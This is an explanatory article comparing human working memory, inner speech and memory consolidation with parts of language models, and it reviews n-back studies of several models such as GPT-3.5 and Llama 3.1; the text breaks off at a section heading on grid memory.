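# Do language models have working memory, inner speech and memory consolidation, and how can their behaviour be tested for them?

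## What are working memory, inner speech and memory consolidation, and what in a language model might correspond to them?

In psychology, working memory is the small store in which a person holds and changes information while doing a task, such as adding up prices in a shop. Inner speech is silent talk to oneself. Memory consolidation turns recent, fragile memories into lasting ones after the experience has ended, partly during sleep.

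Language models, which run chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, are computer programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. They can use what a user wrote many pages earlier, they often write out reasoning before they answer, and some systems save notes and load them in a later conversation. Engineers and psychologists describe these behaviours as working memory, inner speech and memory consolidation, sometimes for convenience and sometimes as a claim that an experiment could test. Telling these two uses apart takes some knowledge of both the human theories and how the models work.

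### Working memory

The British psychologists Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch published the best-known account of working memory in 1974. Several researchers had suggested that short-term memory, the store that lets a person repeat back a telephone number, also serves as the mind's general workspace, but nobody had tested this systematically. *The multicomponent model of working memory fifty years on* (Hitch, Allen and Baddeley, 2024) describes how Baddeley and Hitch filled volunteers' short-term memory with irrelevant material and found that reasoning, comprehension and learning suffered moderately but did not collapse. Short-term storage therefore had to be one part of a larger system.

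Baddeley and Hitch proposed a limited-capacity controller, the central executive, which directs attention, and a store for speech sounds, now called the phonological loop. The loop quickly loses its contents unless the person silently rehearses them. A second store, the visuospatial sketchpad, holds images and locations. Baddeley later added an episodic buffer, which binds sounds, images and long-term knowledge into single representations, and Hitch and colleagues now equate it with the current focus of attention. They acknowledge that critics called the central executive little more than a label for a small person inside the head, and they note that even sophisticated computer simulations of the phonological loop contain no central executive.

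*The interaction between language and working memory*, a review of brain-imaging studies, distinguishes short-term memory, which only stores information, from working memory, which also manipulates it.

In 1956 the psychologist George Miller estimated that people can hold about seven items in mind at once. Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, collected evidence for a lower limit of about four chunks, with a range of three to five. Cowan defines a chunk as a set of concepts strongly associated with one another and much more weakly associated with the other chunks in use. The letters "fbicbsibmirs" are twelve items for most readers, but only four for someone who notices FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS. The limit appears only when people have no chance to regroup or rehearse the items. Cowan also excluded any test in which the display stays visible during recall, because people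 can then look again to refresh their memory.

Some researchers dispute that working memory holds a fixed number of items. *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* describes a growing consensus that limited attention sets the capacity, but continuing disagreement about how to define and measure that attention. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* reports work by Chen and Cowan in which people recalled about three chunks when they could not rehearse silently, regardless of list length or chunk size.

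### Inner speech

The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky gave the founding account of inner speech in the 1930s. *A Penny for Your Thoughts* summarises his view that children first use words to influence what other people do, and later say the same words aloud to themselves to guide their own behaviour. This is private speech, and *The Emergence of Inner Speech and Its Measurement in Atypically Developing Children* dates its start to about three or four years of age. As children develop further, private speech becomes silent inner speech.

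Jean Piaget, the Swiss psychologist who first studied children's private speech, took it as a sign that young children cannot yet adopt another person's point of view. *Private speech*, which compares a language model with children, describes Vygotsky's reply that the talk is a step towards self-control and a tool for thinking. The developmental sequence is still open to doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inner Speech* (2023) notes that the philosopher Daniel Gregory questions Vygotsky's evidence for it.

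The encyclopedia describes inner speech as a mental phenomenon that is tied to a natural language and often available to introspection. Philosophers disagree about its relation to thought. Some hold that it only expresses thoughts already formed in another medium, while others hold that it helps people think, or that some inner speech is itself thinking. Evidence suggests that it aids planning and switching between tasks but is not essential to either. *Inner Speech* (Alderson-Day and Fernyhough, 2015), a broad review, concludes that it has significant functions in cognition, though it varies a good deal between people.

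Inner speech and working memory overlap, since silent rehearsal keeps the phonological loop going. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument by the philosopher Wade Munroe that inner speech can also be a step in reasoning that a person could not simply leave out. Someone doing a long sum in their head may silently repeat "six" until it is time to add it. On Munroe's reading of Baddeley's model, the loop keeps only the sound, so the person must interpret that sound as the number six before going on.

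### Consolidation

People with damage to the hippocampus tend to lose memories from the period before the injury but keep much older ones. In severe cases the loss reaches back fifteen years or more. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, explained this pattern with two systems that learn at different speeds. The hippocampus stores a new experience quickly, through large changes in the connections between its neurons. The neocortex, the brain's outer layer, learns slowly. Each time the hippocampus reinstates a memory, during recall, rehearsal or sleep, the connections in the neocortex change slightly, and after many repetitions the memory no longer depends on the hippocampus.

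The argument that a brain needs the slow system came from experiments on artificial neural networks. A network that adjusts its connections in small steps, on many examples mixed together, gradually learns structure, for instance that robins and canaries resemble each other more than either resembles an oak. Rapid training on something new can disrupt what it has already learned. In a 1989 simulation by Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen, a network learned one list of word pairs and then trained on a second. It lost practically the whole first list before it gave any correct answer from the second, whereas people in the same kind of test forget gradually. They called this catastrophic interference. Continuing to train on the old material alongside the new greatly reduces the damage, and on this theory replay from the hippocampus provides the mixing.

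Later work has both supported and complicated the theory. *Rapid runtime learning by curating small datasets of high-quality items* describes recordings from the hippocampus of animals in which patterns of activity from waking behaviour repeat, sped up, during rest and sleep. But *Evidence for complementary learning systems within the hippocampus* cites findings that people can pick up structure within minutes, perhaps using the hippocampus itself, which does not fit a clean split between a fast store of episodes and a slow learner of regularities.

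### One conversation inside a language model

Today's language models are distantly related to the networks in the 1995 theory, and they also learn by small adjustments over many mixed examples. Training produces a set of numbers, the weights, which hold the model's lasting knowledge of language and the world. The weights do not change in ordinary use.

Suppose a user types that she bought three notebooks at 4 euros each and a pen at 2 euros, and asks what she spent. The software first splits her message into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own number in a fixed list. The software can turn these tokens back into the same text. It then places them in the context window, the text that the model can read when it produces its next word. The window usually also contains instructions from the company that runs the service.

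Next the model converts every token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Two things happen in a typical layer. Attention lets each position draw on earlier ones, and a further calculation then works on each position separately. Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, gives a plain description of attention. The current position gives every earlier position a score, the model turns the scores into shares that add up to one, and it takes the average of what the earlier positions contain, weighted by those shares. In symbols, if position j receives the score s(j), its share is

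a(j) = exp(s(j)) / [exp(s(1)) + exp(s(2)) + … + exp(s(n))]

and the output is the sum of a(j) × v(j), where v(j) is the information that position j offers. Each layer has several such operations, called attention heads, running side by side. Each position also has a running list of numbers, the residual stream, from which every layer reads and to which every layer adds its result.

All these temporary numbers are activations. The activations at the question mark, for example, may represent that the notebooks cost twelve euros in total, even if no word on the screen shows it.

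At the last position, the model's final layer produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program picks one token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again to get the next. The chosen token stays in the context window, but the program usually discards the probabilities of all the others, which is the first point where information is lost. To avoid repeating the whole calculation for each new token, the program stores some of the activations for earlier positions in a key-value cache. The cache adds no information, because the program can rebuild the same numbers (up to rounding) by running the same text through the same weights.

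The model may answer "14" at once, or it may first write a chain of thought, such as "three notebooks cost 12, and 12 plus 2 makes 14". Once it has written "12", later steps can read that token just as they read the user's words. If it never writes "12", the intermediate result can exist only in the activations, and it may not exist there either, since a model can reach the answer without calculating 12 along the way.

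The user then asks what the total would be with a second pen. The software sends the earlier messages again with the new one, and the model processes all of the text. Some services leave out the earlier chain of thought. The written "12" is then gone, along with all the activations for the chain of thought, and the model has only the question and the answer "14" from the first exchange. When the user closes the conversation, the weights are the same as before it began. In the next conversation, the model has no information about the notebooks unless the software saved a note and adds it to the context window, or the developer has since used the conversation for training.

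### What counts as a functional analogue

A functional analogue of a mental capacity is something in a model that plays the same role as the human capacity, whatever it is made of and whether or not anything is felt. A heart-lung machine is a functional analogue of a heart in the same way, because it moves blood round the body without muscle. *United Minds or Isolated Agents?* (2025) uses the phrase in much this sense. It observes that some attention heads specialise in particular patterns instead of spreading over all the text, and asks whether such selective processing within a finite context window amounts to a functional analogue of human working memory.

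To judge whether part of a language model corresponds to working memory, inner speech or memory consolidation, one has to specify the role that process plays: which information enters it, what happens to that information, and which later behaviour depends on it. A part of the model may fill only some of that role. It may also fill the role by quite different means, so a match in function doesn't show whether the model computes as the brain does.

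Theories of human memory and inner speech mix function with experience. Hitch and colleagues describe the episodic buffer as a store that people access by conscious awareness, and the usual definitions of inner speech mention introspection. A claim that a language model has a functional analogue is only about function. If an experiment showed that a model holds an unwritten number and uses it three steps later, that would be evidence of a store, but it would not show whether the model is aware of the number. Likewise, someone who is certain that language models feel nothing has not shown that they lack such a store.

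### The candidates

Five parts of a language model, or of the software around it, are plausible candidates.

| Part of the system | Human capacity it might match | Main reason for | Main reason against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | Working memory, especially its stores | It holds the material of the current task, ready for use | It keeps the text word for word, and the model cannot select or revise what is in it |
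| Activations | Working memory; inner speech that stays unwritten | They combine and transform information during the task and are temporary | The program can recompute them from the text, so nothing has to be kept alive |
| Chain of thought | Private speech or inner speech; also a scratch pad | The model produces words and then uses them on the way to an answer | The words are written out like a message, and the answer may not depend on them |
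| External notes | A fast store for new experience, like the hippocampus | The software can write them at once, and they outlast the conversation | They have no effect until they return to the context window as text |
| Weights | Long-term memory in the neocortex | They hold general knowledge from slow, mixed training | They do not change in use, so nothing passes into them from a conversation |

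Among engineers, the context window has the most support as the counterpart to working memory. According to *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026), Anthropic, which makes Claude, defines it as the working memory available to the model during generation. *Memory in the Loop* (2026) applies Baddeley's scheme for working memory, treating the language model as the central executive and the window as the buffer.

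*Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) takes its definition of working memory from Baddeley, stresses active control under limited resources, and classes the ordinary context window as a passive, read-only buffer, which would fall short of working memory. "Read-only" is an overstatement, since the model adds a token to the window at every step and can write itself a corrected list further down. But it cannot erase or rewrite what is already there without other software. Supporters of the comparison with working memory can reply that attention provides the control, because it selects afresh from the window at each step. That reply has some force, but accepting it means accepting that the window alone is at most a store.

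Limited size is a weaker similarity between working memory and the context window than it seems. A person holds about four chunks, while *Model-Native Computing Architecture* credits Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older Google model, with up to 10 million tokens. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) tried to make models more human by cutting the window to 12, 24, 48 or 120 of the 188 trials in a learning game. Most models then chose less accurately, but they still picked their own goals differently from people and, if anything, tested hypotheses systematically less often. The paper calls this trimming a "crude approximation" of human memory limits. Working memory and the context window also fail differently. In the tests in *Memory in the Loop*, the model failed tasks abruptly, exactly when the span of facts it needed exceeded the window.

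Activations are a better match for the "working" in working memory, because they are where the model combines items and derives new ones. *Memory for Large Language Models* (2026) describes attention with its key-value cache as a transient working memory in which a position finds earlier material by its content. A person who stops rehearsing a telephone number soon forgets it, but activations do not seem to fade in this way while the text remains in the context window.

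A model's chain of thought is closer to private speech (talking aloud to oneself) than to inner speech, because anyone with access to the text can read it, whereas inner speech is silent. For either comparison to hold, the written reasoning would also have to guide the model's answer and not simply accompany it. Vygotsky was interested in children's self-talk because it guides what the child does next. Words that the model represents but never writes are a separate candidate for inner speech, and only methods that examine activations can detect them directly.

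*Memory in the Loop* relates external notes to the theory of long-term working memory, which Anders Ericsson and Walter Kintsch put forward in 1995. In that theory, experts extend their working capacity by retrieving information very quickly and reliably from long-term memory. *Memory in the Loop* argues that a store outside the context window can do the same for a model if retrieval is quick enough. It also points out that the model reprocesses everything in the window at every step, while a fact in an outside store takes compute only when the model fetches it. External notes also resemble the hippocampus in being quick to write, but the hippocampus replays what it has stored and a file of sentences does not.

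Consolidation is a process, so none of the five parts can correspond to it alone. It would require moving information from the context window or notes into the weights, so that the model can still use it once the original text is gone. This does not happen in standard chat use, but developers can do it through further training. The 1995 theory suggests that training a model hard on a few new facts may damage what it knew before.

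### Why "working memory" is an awkward term for a model

Human memory tests work because the experimenter takes the material away before recall. A model given a list of letters in its context window can still access the list when it answers. Cowan ruled out the equivalent situation for people, in which the display stays visible during recall. A person who could see the list during the test might still lose their place or misread a line, but nobody would attribute those mistakes to a small working memory.

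Gong concludes that, since a language model's whole sequence stays in the input and nothing is forgotten, any limit must arise when the model retrieves an earlier item and uses it to decide. *Memory for Large Language Models* reports that models with long windows often fail to use their nominal capacity, and *Model-Native Computing Architecture* compares the gap to a computer with 256 terabytes of advertised address space but only 16 gigabytes of physical memory. Calling such a failure a full working memory would suggest that the missing item had dropped out, but it is still in the text.

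The term fits better when the model uses information that isn't in the transcript. In the conversation about the notebooks, the prices are in the transcript, so the model can consult them at any time. But if it works out the twelve euros without writing the number down, then to use it later it must either retrieve it from the activations of an earlier position or calculate it again. The two can look exactly alike from the outside.

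## What would each comparison predict about a model's behaviour?

One correct answer cannot show whether a model retrieved a number or recalculated it. The pattern of errors across many answers might, if the researcher predicts beforehand how the errors should change when the task changes. Psychologists have documented such patterns in people for more than a century, and researchers can use them to make predictions about models. Later studies have cast doubt on several of the human findings, which weakens the predictions based on them.

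### Same score, same signature, same cause

A model and a person can be alike in three ways, each harder to show than the one before. They can get the same score on a test. They can show the same signature, a pattern of successes and errors across conditions that marks a particular capacity. Or the signature can have the same cause in both.

Suppose a person and two computer programs each try to repeat 40 lists of letters in the right order, ten at each of four lengths. These invented results show how many lists each one gets right.

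| | 4 letters | 6 letters | 8 letters | 10 letters | Total out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 10 | 9 | 4 | 1 | 24 |
| Program A | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Program B | 10 | 9 | 4 | 1 | 24 |

The person, program A and program B all score 60 per cent. Program A's memory is nothing like the person's, because it can store a list of any length, but it misreads the instruction on four lists in ten and puts the letters in alphabetical order. Program B reproduces the person's pattern of results only because its programmer copied average human results from a textbook and made the program fail at those rates. Presenting the lists while the person counts aloud would reveal the difference, because the person will get worse, while program B has no textbook figure for counting and will perform as before.

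Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, give a precise measure of likeness in scores. They tested 50 people on ten memory tasks, including one in which digits appeared on a screen one at a time, and found that people could repeat 6.88 digits on average. To compare people with a model, they rescale the scores on each task to run from 0 to 1 and calculate

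likeness = 1 − ∫ |F(t) − G(t)| dt

where F(t) is the share of people who score t or less, and G(t) is the same share for the model's attempts. The integral, known as the Wasserstein distance, is the area between the two curves. A likeness of 1 means that the scores have the same distribution. It does not mean that people and the model fail on the same items.

Here, people and a model share a cause if the same kind of limit produces their behaviour, whatever they are made of. For example, similar items might compete with one another at the moment of recall in both. A shared cause is the hardest likeness to establish, partly because psychologists often disagree about the cause in people.

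### Ordinary explanations for a human-like result

A model may behave like a person in a memory test for reasons unrelated to memory. It may also do well by reading the answer from its context window. If so, its recall should be accurate even at loads no person could manage, and conditions that matter only to someone working from memory should have no effect.

A model could also make typical human mistakes by copying them, much as program B did, because its training text includes descriptions of classic psychology experiments and their results. In that case, its mistakes should match people's most closely on well-known versions of a test, and less closely when the experimenter changes the procedure in a way that the literature does not cover.

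Like program A, the model may also have failed to understand the task. If so, it should make mistakes even in the easiest condition, and clearer instructions or a worked example should remove many of them.

### Predictions from working memory

The most basic prediction is that a model with a functional analogue of working memory should make more errors as it has to keep track of more items. Similarly, a person who can reliably repeat six digits will usually fail with ten. A test of the model has to add items while keeping the text about the same length, since a longer text might itself cause errors.

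The kind of error a model makes matters too. In the n-back task, the subject says whether each item in a stream matches the item N places earlier. If N is two and the letters are K, R, T, K, the second K is a lure, because it matches the letter three places back instead of two. Someone who relies partly on a feeling that K came up recently may wrongly call it a match. If a model has an analogue of this kind of memory, its wrong "match" answers should cluster on lures. A model that misunderstood the instruction and compared each letter with the one three places back would also accept this lure, but it would miss the true matches.

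Word length gives a more specific prediction. In *Word Length and the Structure of Short-Term Memory*, Baddeley, Thomson and Buchanan (1975) asked students to repeat lists of five country names in order. On average, students put 4.17 names in the right place when the names were short, such as Chad and Cuba, and 2.80 when they were long, such as Czechoslovakia and Nicaragua. In another experiment, the words had equal numbers of syllables and speech sounds but took different times to say. Students recalled 72.2 per cent of the quick ones, such as "bishop", and 61.6 per cent of the slow ones, such as "Friday". Across words of one to five syllables, people could remember about as many as they could read aloud in 1.8 seconds. Baddeley and colleagues inferred that people hold words in a speech-based store limited by duration.

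This result now looks much less secure. Guitard, Neath and Surprenant (2025), in *Word length vs. lexical factors*, point out that the advantage of quickly spoken words appears only with the 1975 set, and not with three other sets of words that differed in speaking time. The broader advantage of words with fewer syllables has also disappeared in several experiments that matched short and long words more carefully. Short words tend to have more neighbours, meaning words that differ from them by one letter or sound, as "cat" differs from "bat", and people remember words with many neighbours better. In one study, Guitard and colleagues matched their words on 17 properties, including number of neighbours, and found no effect of length.

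People recall short words better than long ones, and this pattern has several possible causes. Long words may fade because people rehearse them more slowly, or because they take longer to say at recall. The psychologist Campoy showed people words for 300 milliseconds each, too fast for much rehearsal, and short words still had the advantage. He suggested that each long word disturbs the words before it more than a short one does. Since the pattern could have several causes even in people, finding it in a model would not show which cause was at work.

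If a model has an analogue of the speech-based store, its recall should be worse for words that take longer to say, even though a text model never says them. But long words are often rare, and the software may split them into more tokens, so a model could recall them less well for reasons unrelated to speech. The doubts about the 1975 set are a reason to test models with several sets of words, because a model that shows the speaking-time effect with every set would match the textbook account more closely than people do.

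Holding something in mind should also interfere with other work. In the experiments of Baddeley and Hitch, people kept random digits in memory while they worked. Baddeley and colleagues report that three digits barely affected performance, but six made it worse. A model with an analogue of working memory should show a similar pattern, with little effect from a small load and worse performance under a larger one. If digits that the model may ignore lower its performance as much as digits that it must remember, the extra text is more likely to be the cause than the memory load.

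If a model's memory works like a person's, some of its recall should not change under load or with longer items. When people can recall a list in any order, they do well on the last few items. Baddeley and colleagues report that this advantage remains when people also hold six digits in memory, and that it is the same size for short words, long words and proverbs. A model that got worse at everything under load would not match the human pattern.

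### Predictions from inner speech

Inner speech makes no sound, so experimenters often study it by interfering with it. In the last two experiments of their 1975 series, Baddeley and colleagues had volunteers repeatedly count aloud from one to eight while reading lists of words. Recall fell sharply, and volunteers no longer remembered short words better than long ones. When volunteers heard the words instead, counting reduced recall less, and they still remembered short words better. The experimenters concluded that counting blocks the step that turns print into speech, which heard words do not need.

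The damage was selective, and the main prediction is that it would be selective in models too. If a model uses words to work through a task, then stopping it from writing them, or making it write something irrelevant, should harm verbal tasks more than tasks such as comparing two patterns. Baddeley's theory predicts the same for people, because images have a store of their own. An equal loss on every task would suggest a general distraction. Baddeley and colleagues raise this possibility for people as well, since counting takes some attention whether or not it blocks speech. The loss need not be total, since inner speech helps people plan but they can plan without it.

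The amount of self-talk should also vary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that people often talk to themselves in fragments, such as "Here!" on finding something they had lost, and use fuller sentences when weighing a difficult decision. This fits Vygotsky's view that children talk to themselves to guide their own behaviour, which suggests that self-talk should increase when a task gets harder and grow shorter as the task becomes familiar. These expectations come from theory and everyday observation, so they carry less weight than the counting experiments.

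The length of a model's chain of thought is the natural thing to measure, but a harder problem may simply have more steps to write down, and developers may have trained the model to answer at a certain length. "Practice" also needs a definition, because it can mean earlier examples in the same conversation or further training on similar problems, and the two might give different results.

Putting something into words can also make people worse at remembering it. *Why Verbalization of Non-Verbal Memory Reduces Recognition Accuracy* describes a 1990 experiment in which Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a 30-second video of a bank robbery. Half of the participants then described the robber's face in words, and all of them tried to pick him out of eight photographs. Those who had described him did worse, an effect psychologists call verbal overshadowing. Greater caution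 does not seem to explain it, because people who have described the face usually err in such tests by choosing the wrong one and seldom by saying that the culprit is absent.

This finding has held up better than the one about word length. *No relationship between researcher impact and replication effect* reports that 23 laboratories repeated the experiment and their combined results confirmed it. *Lineup identification in young and older witnesses* reports the same harm in both age groups, with new material. However, *Different types of facial description alter the confidence–accuracy relationship* notes that describing a face sometimes improves recognition.

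If a chain of thought works like inner speech, writing should make a model worse on some tasks, mainly those that depend on details that are hard to put into words. Alternatively, written steps may help on tasks that have steps to write and make no difference on others. Even then, a model might do badly after describing a picture, for instance because it relies on its own inaccurate description instead of the picture. People may do the same, in which case this reliance could be the shared cause rather than a rival explanation.

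### Predictions from memory consolidation

Unlike people, a language model does not change during twelve hours away from a task, so the predictions about consolidation apply only to a system with some offline process, such as further training on saved conversations.

In *Human relational memory requires time and sleep* (2007), Jeffrey Ellenbogen and colleagues tested whether people can gain knowledge offline. They taught 56 people five pairs, in which A ranked above B, B above C, C above D, D above E, and E above F, without telling them that the pairs formed a single ranking. After a delay, they asked about items that the participants had never seen together: B and D, C and E, and B and E. Participants could not answer by remembering that one item always won, because B, C, D and E had each ranked higher in one pair and lower in another.

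People tested after 20 minutes answered 52 per cent of these questions correctly, which is about chance, while those tested after 12 or 24 hours got more than 75 per cent right. All the groups still remembered over 85 per cent of the original pairs, so they differed in what they could infer from them. Sleep helped further with the most distant pair, B and E, which people who had slept got right 93 per cent of the time, against 69 per cent for people who had been awake for the same 12 hours. Sleep did not make them more confident.

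Later results are weaker and less consistent. In *Sleep-related benefits to transitive inference are modulated by encoding strength*, Foldes, Santamaria and Lewis (2023) found that people answered 62 per cent of questions correctly after sleep and 53 per cent after a day awake. Only the sleep group was reliably above chance, but the difference between the groups was not significant overall, though it was clear among people who had learned the original pairs well. In *Memory reactivation in slow wave sleep enhances relational learning in humans*, Santamaria, Kashif and colleagues (2024) played sounds to people in deep sleep that were linked to the material they had learned. Well-timed sounds improved only the most distant inferences. *Examining the effects of time of day and sleep on generalization* used a different kind of test and found no advantage of a night's sleep over a day awake.

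An offline process that resembles consolidation should let a model answer the B and E question without any new facts. The researcher must remove the original pairs from the context window, because a model that still has them there may chain them together on the spot. The pairs should also be invented, because the model may have learned a real ranking in its original training. A simpler prediction, which needs the same precautions, is that the model should still be able to answer questions about the learned material after the researcher has deleted the conversation and any notes, just as old memories often survive damage to the hippocampus.

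The last prediction concerns resistance to later learning. In 1924 the psychologists Jenkins and Dallenbach reported that people recall more after sleep than after the same period awake. This does not show that sleep strengthens a memory. According to *The role of sleep for memory consolidation* (Abel, Nickl and colleagues, 2023), a sleeper may remember more simply because nothing new disturbs the memory, or because a quiet brain can do its usual consolidation more efficiently.

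To test for strengthening, an experimenter has to introduce the disturbance after sleep. Ellenbogen and colleagues did this in 2006. People learned pairs such as "blanket" with "village", and some later learned a new partner for the same word, such as "blanket" with "rubber". Abel and colleagues repeated the experiment with 120 people and their own 20 word pairs. After 12 hours asleep or awake, half of each group learned new partners for the same first words. Those people then recalled 78 per cent of the original pairs if they had slept and 54 per cent if they had not. Among people who learned no second list, the figures were 97 and 95 per cent. This matched the 2006 result, which came from only 12 people in each condition. Payne, Tucker and colleagues also found that people forgot fewer word pairs over a waking day when they had a night's sleep first.

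Bailes, Caldwell and colleagues (2020), in *Does sleep protect memories against interference?*, tested 97 students and found that learning a second list impaired memory of the first about as much after sleep as after a day awake. Abel and colleagues regard the question as open. They add that people in their own study who learned no second list scored so close to 100 per cent that there was little room for sleep to improve their scores, which may have exaggerated its apparent protection against interference.

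In the equivalent test for a model, researchers train it on one set of pairs, run the offline process, train it on a competing set, and then test it on the first. If the model forgets less than a copy that skipped the offline process, the result would fit the comparison with memory consolidation. But extra practice on the first set during the offline process could produce the same result, so the copy should get the same amount of practice in another form.

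### The predictions side by side

Later work disputes some of the human results in the second column, and others rest on theory. The table marks both kinds.

| Manipulation | Human result | What an analogue predicts | What a plain alternative predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Working memory:** more items to hold | People repeat about seven digits | Errors rise with the number of items, even in texts of equal length | Reading back: no decline at loads that defeat people |
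| Lures in the n-back task | Expected: a sense of recency leads people to accept lures | Wrong "match" answers cluster on lures | Misunderstanding: the model accepts lures and also misses true matches |
| Longer words | Worse recall in order (disputed) | Worse recall of words that take longer to say | Reading back: no effect. Copying: the textbook effect with every set of words |
| A second task | Three digits cost almost nothing, six cost more | A cost that appears only beyond a small load | Digits that the model may ignore do as much harm |
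| **Inner speech:** blocking words | Counting aloud harms recall of read words more than heard ones | Verbal tasks suffer most | General distraction: every task suffers alike |
| Harder or more familiar tasks | Expected from theory: more self-talk, then shorter self-talk | Reasoning grows with difficulty and shrinks with practice | Length follows the number of steps, or the developer's training |
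| Describing before recognising | Worse recognition of faces in many tests, better in some | Writing harms tasks that words capture badly | Writing helps or makes no difference |
| **Consolidation:** an offline period without new facts | Inference rises from chance to over 75 per cent (weaker in later studies) | New inferences after the offline process | Reading back: correct answers only while the pairs are in the context window |
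| Distant inferences | Sleep helps most with the widest gap (disputed) | The offline process helps most with the widest gap | The model knew the ranking already, so the gap makes no difference |
| Removing the source | Old memories often survive damage to the hippocampus | The model still answers without the text or notes | Reading back: the knowledge disappears with the text |
| A competing list afterwards | Less forgetting after sleep (disputed) | Less forgetting after the offline process | Extra practice of any kind protects just as well |

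## Do models get worse when they must keep track of more items?

Some language models make more errors as they have to keep track of more items. The first study to measure this put one model's limit at about three items, close to the human limit. Later work showed that several models were doing an easier task than the one they were instructed to do. Most of the evidence comes from the n-back task, which the psychologist Wayne Kirchner introduced in 1958.

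### How the n-back task works

The subject compares each new letter with the one N places earlier. A short 2-back list should go like this:

| Letter shown | K | R | K | T | R | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter two places back | none | none | K | R | K | T |
| Correct answer | no match | no match | match | no match | no match (lure) | match |

The second R is the lure because it matches the letter three places back. Someone working from memory has to keep the last two letters in order, add each new letter and drop the oldest. A larger N therefore means a longer list to update.

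The share of correct answers is a poor score for this task, because most letters are not matches. Suppose a list has 24 letters, of which 8 are matches and 16 are not. A subject says "match" for 6 of the 8 matches, a hit rate of 0.75, and also for 6 of the other 16, a false-alarm rate of 0.375. Psychologists combine the two rates in a measure of sensitivity, d' (pronounced "d-prime"):

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

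The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.5) is 0. Here z(0.75) is 0.67 and z(0.375) is −0.32, so d' is 0.99. This subject got 16 of the 24 letters right. Someone who answered "no match" every time would also get 16 right, but their hit and false-alarm rates would be equal, so their d' would be zero.

### A limit of about three in GPT-3.5

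Gong, Wan and Wang (2024), in *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT*, tested GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that ran ChatGPT, on 50 lists of this kind at each level from 1-back to 3-back. The model received the letters one at a time and replied "m" for a match or a dash for no match. They defined its capacity as the N at which d' falls to about 1. GPT-3.5's d' fell as N rose and reached about 1 at 3-back. People also do clearly worse at 3-back, so Gong and colleagues concluded that the model had a similar limit and suggested that its low-level mechanisms might resemble human working memory in some respects.

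A memory limit explains some of their other results less well. When they surrounded each letter with symbols such as # and %, the model's d' was not reliably above 1 even at 1-back, and it did not change reliably with N. Six smaller models showed the same pattern without any symbols. A model that struggles to remember a single letter has some problem other than limited memory capacity. GPT-4, OpenAI's stronger model, stayed above 1 at all three levels of N, but it was too expensive to test further.

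### Doing a different task

Hu and Lewis (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, suspected that models scored poorly at least partly because they misunderstood the task. They used the same lists but made each model name the two letters it was comparing. In the example above, a model doing 2-back should answer the third letter with "K and K are identical". If it writes "K and R are different", it has compared K with the letter one place back. A person who did this throughout would seem to have misunderstood the instructions, rather than to have a small memory.

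Each test began with a complete worked example of 24 letters. The eight models fell into three tiers, and this table shows how often they named the correct earlier letter. The number in a model's name is its size in billions of weights.

| Tier | Models | 1-back | 2-back | 3-back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Qwen 1.5 14B and 32B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B | 100% | 9–15% | 8–22% |
| Middling | Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 57% | 36% |
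| Middling | GPT-3.5 | 100% | 51% | 43% |
| Strong | Qwen 2 72B | 100% | 81% | 84% |
| Strong | Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | 99% | 93% |

Hu and Lewis then studied one model from each tier. The weakest, Qwen 1.5 14B, gave 1-back answers almost every time, whether it was told to do 2-back or 3-back. As another check of its understanding, they measured the probability it assigned to ready-written sets of 1-back, 2-back and 3-back answers. Under 2-back instructions, it assigned the highest probability to the 1-back answers, even after the worked example. They also tried coaching it as an experimenter would coach a person, with lists of four letters and a correction after each mistake. In ten attempts, it never got two lists right in a row.

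Gemma 2 27B started with the right task but drifted away from it. By about halfway through the 2-back lists, it was giving more 1-back answers than 2-back ones. In the 3-back lists, 2-back answers took over sooner. Hu and Lewis suspected that the model was following its own earlier mistakes, which stayed in its context window. To test this, they filled the start of each list with 1-back answers. The more of these they included, the more the model kept giving 1-back answers, despite the instructions. Correct answers at the start influenced it much less.

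Hu and Lewis attribute GPT-3.5's low average scores to the same drift, although the step-by-step results they present for this tier come from Gemma. If they are right, a d' of about 1 at 3-back could be an average of good answers early in the list and answers to an easier question later.

Llama 3.1 70B understood 2-back from the instructions alone, so Hu and Lewis raised N to 10. With instructions alone, it correctly judged whether a letter matched the one 10 places earlier 71.92 per cent of the time. They then added a complete example list for each level from 1-back up to the level being tested. With these examples, the model scored 90.08 per cent at both 8-back and 9-back, and 84.75 per cent at 10-back. It also named the correct earlier letter 71.67 per cent of the time at 10-back, up from 57.1 per cent. In a separate test, Hu and Lewis measured the probability the model assigned to ready-written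 answers for different levels of the task. For every N from 1 to 9, the answers for the correct level were the most probable, and the others were less probable the further their level was from N.

These scores are far better than a limit of three would allow, but they overstate the model's ability. Eight of every 24 letters are matches, so a subject who always answered "different" would score 66.7 per cent. The percentages also correspond to whole numbers of answers out of 1,200, which is 50 lists of 24 letters, so they seem to include the first ten letters of each list, for which the right answer is that no letter exists ten places back. If the model got all of those ten right, it named the correct letter in only about half of the remaining cases. That is still about ten times better than picking one of the 20 possible consonants at random, but it is a clear decline from 3-back.

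Understanding also depended on how the experimenters explained the task. The interactive coaching, which is closer to what human volunteers receive, cut Llama 3.1 70B's score at 3-back from 93 to 62 per cent. When Hu and Lewis told the models to write out the last N letters before every answer, even the weak models improved a great deal, which shows that they could find the right letter once the instructions spelled out each step. Hu and Lewis exclude this version from their main results because a person would not have time to recite all the letters.

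Since then, researchers have had more reason to show that a model is doing the intended task before they interpret its errors. Gong's October 2026 study, for instance, gave each model three solved lists before the test.

### Remembering places on a grid

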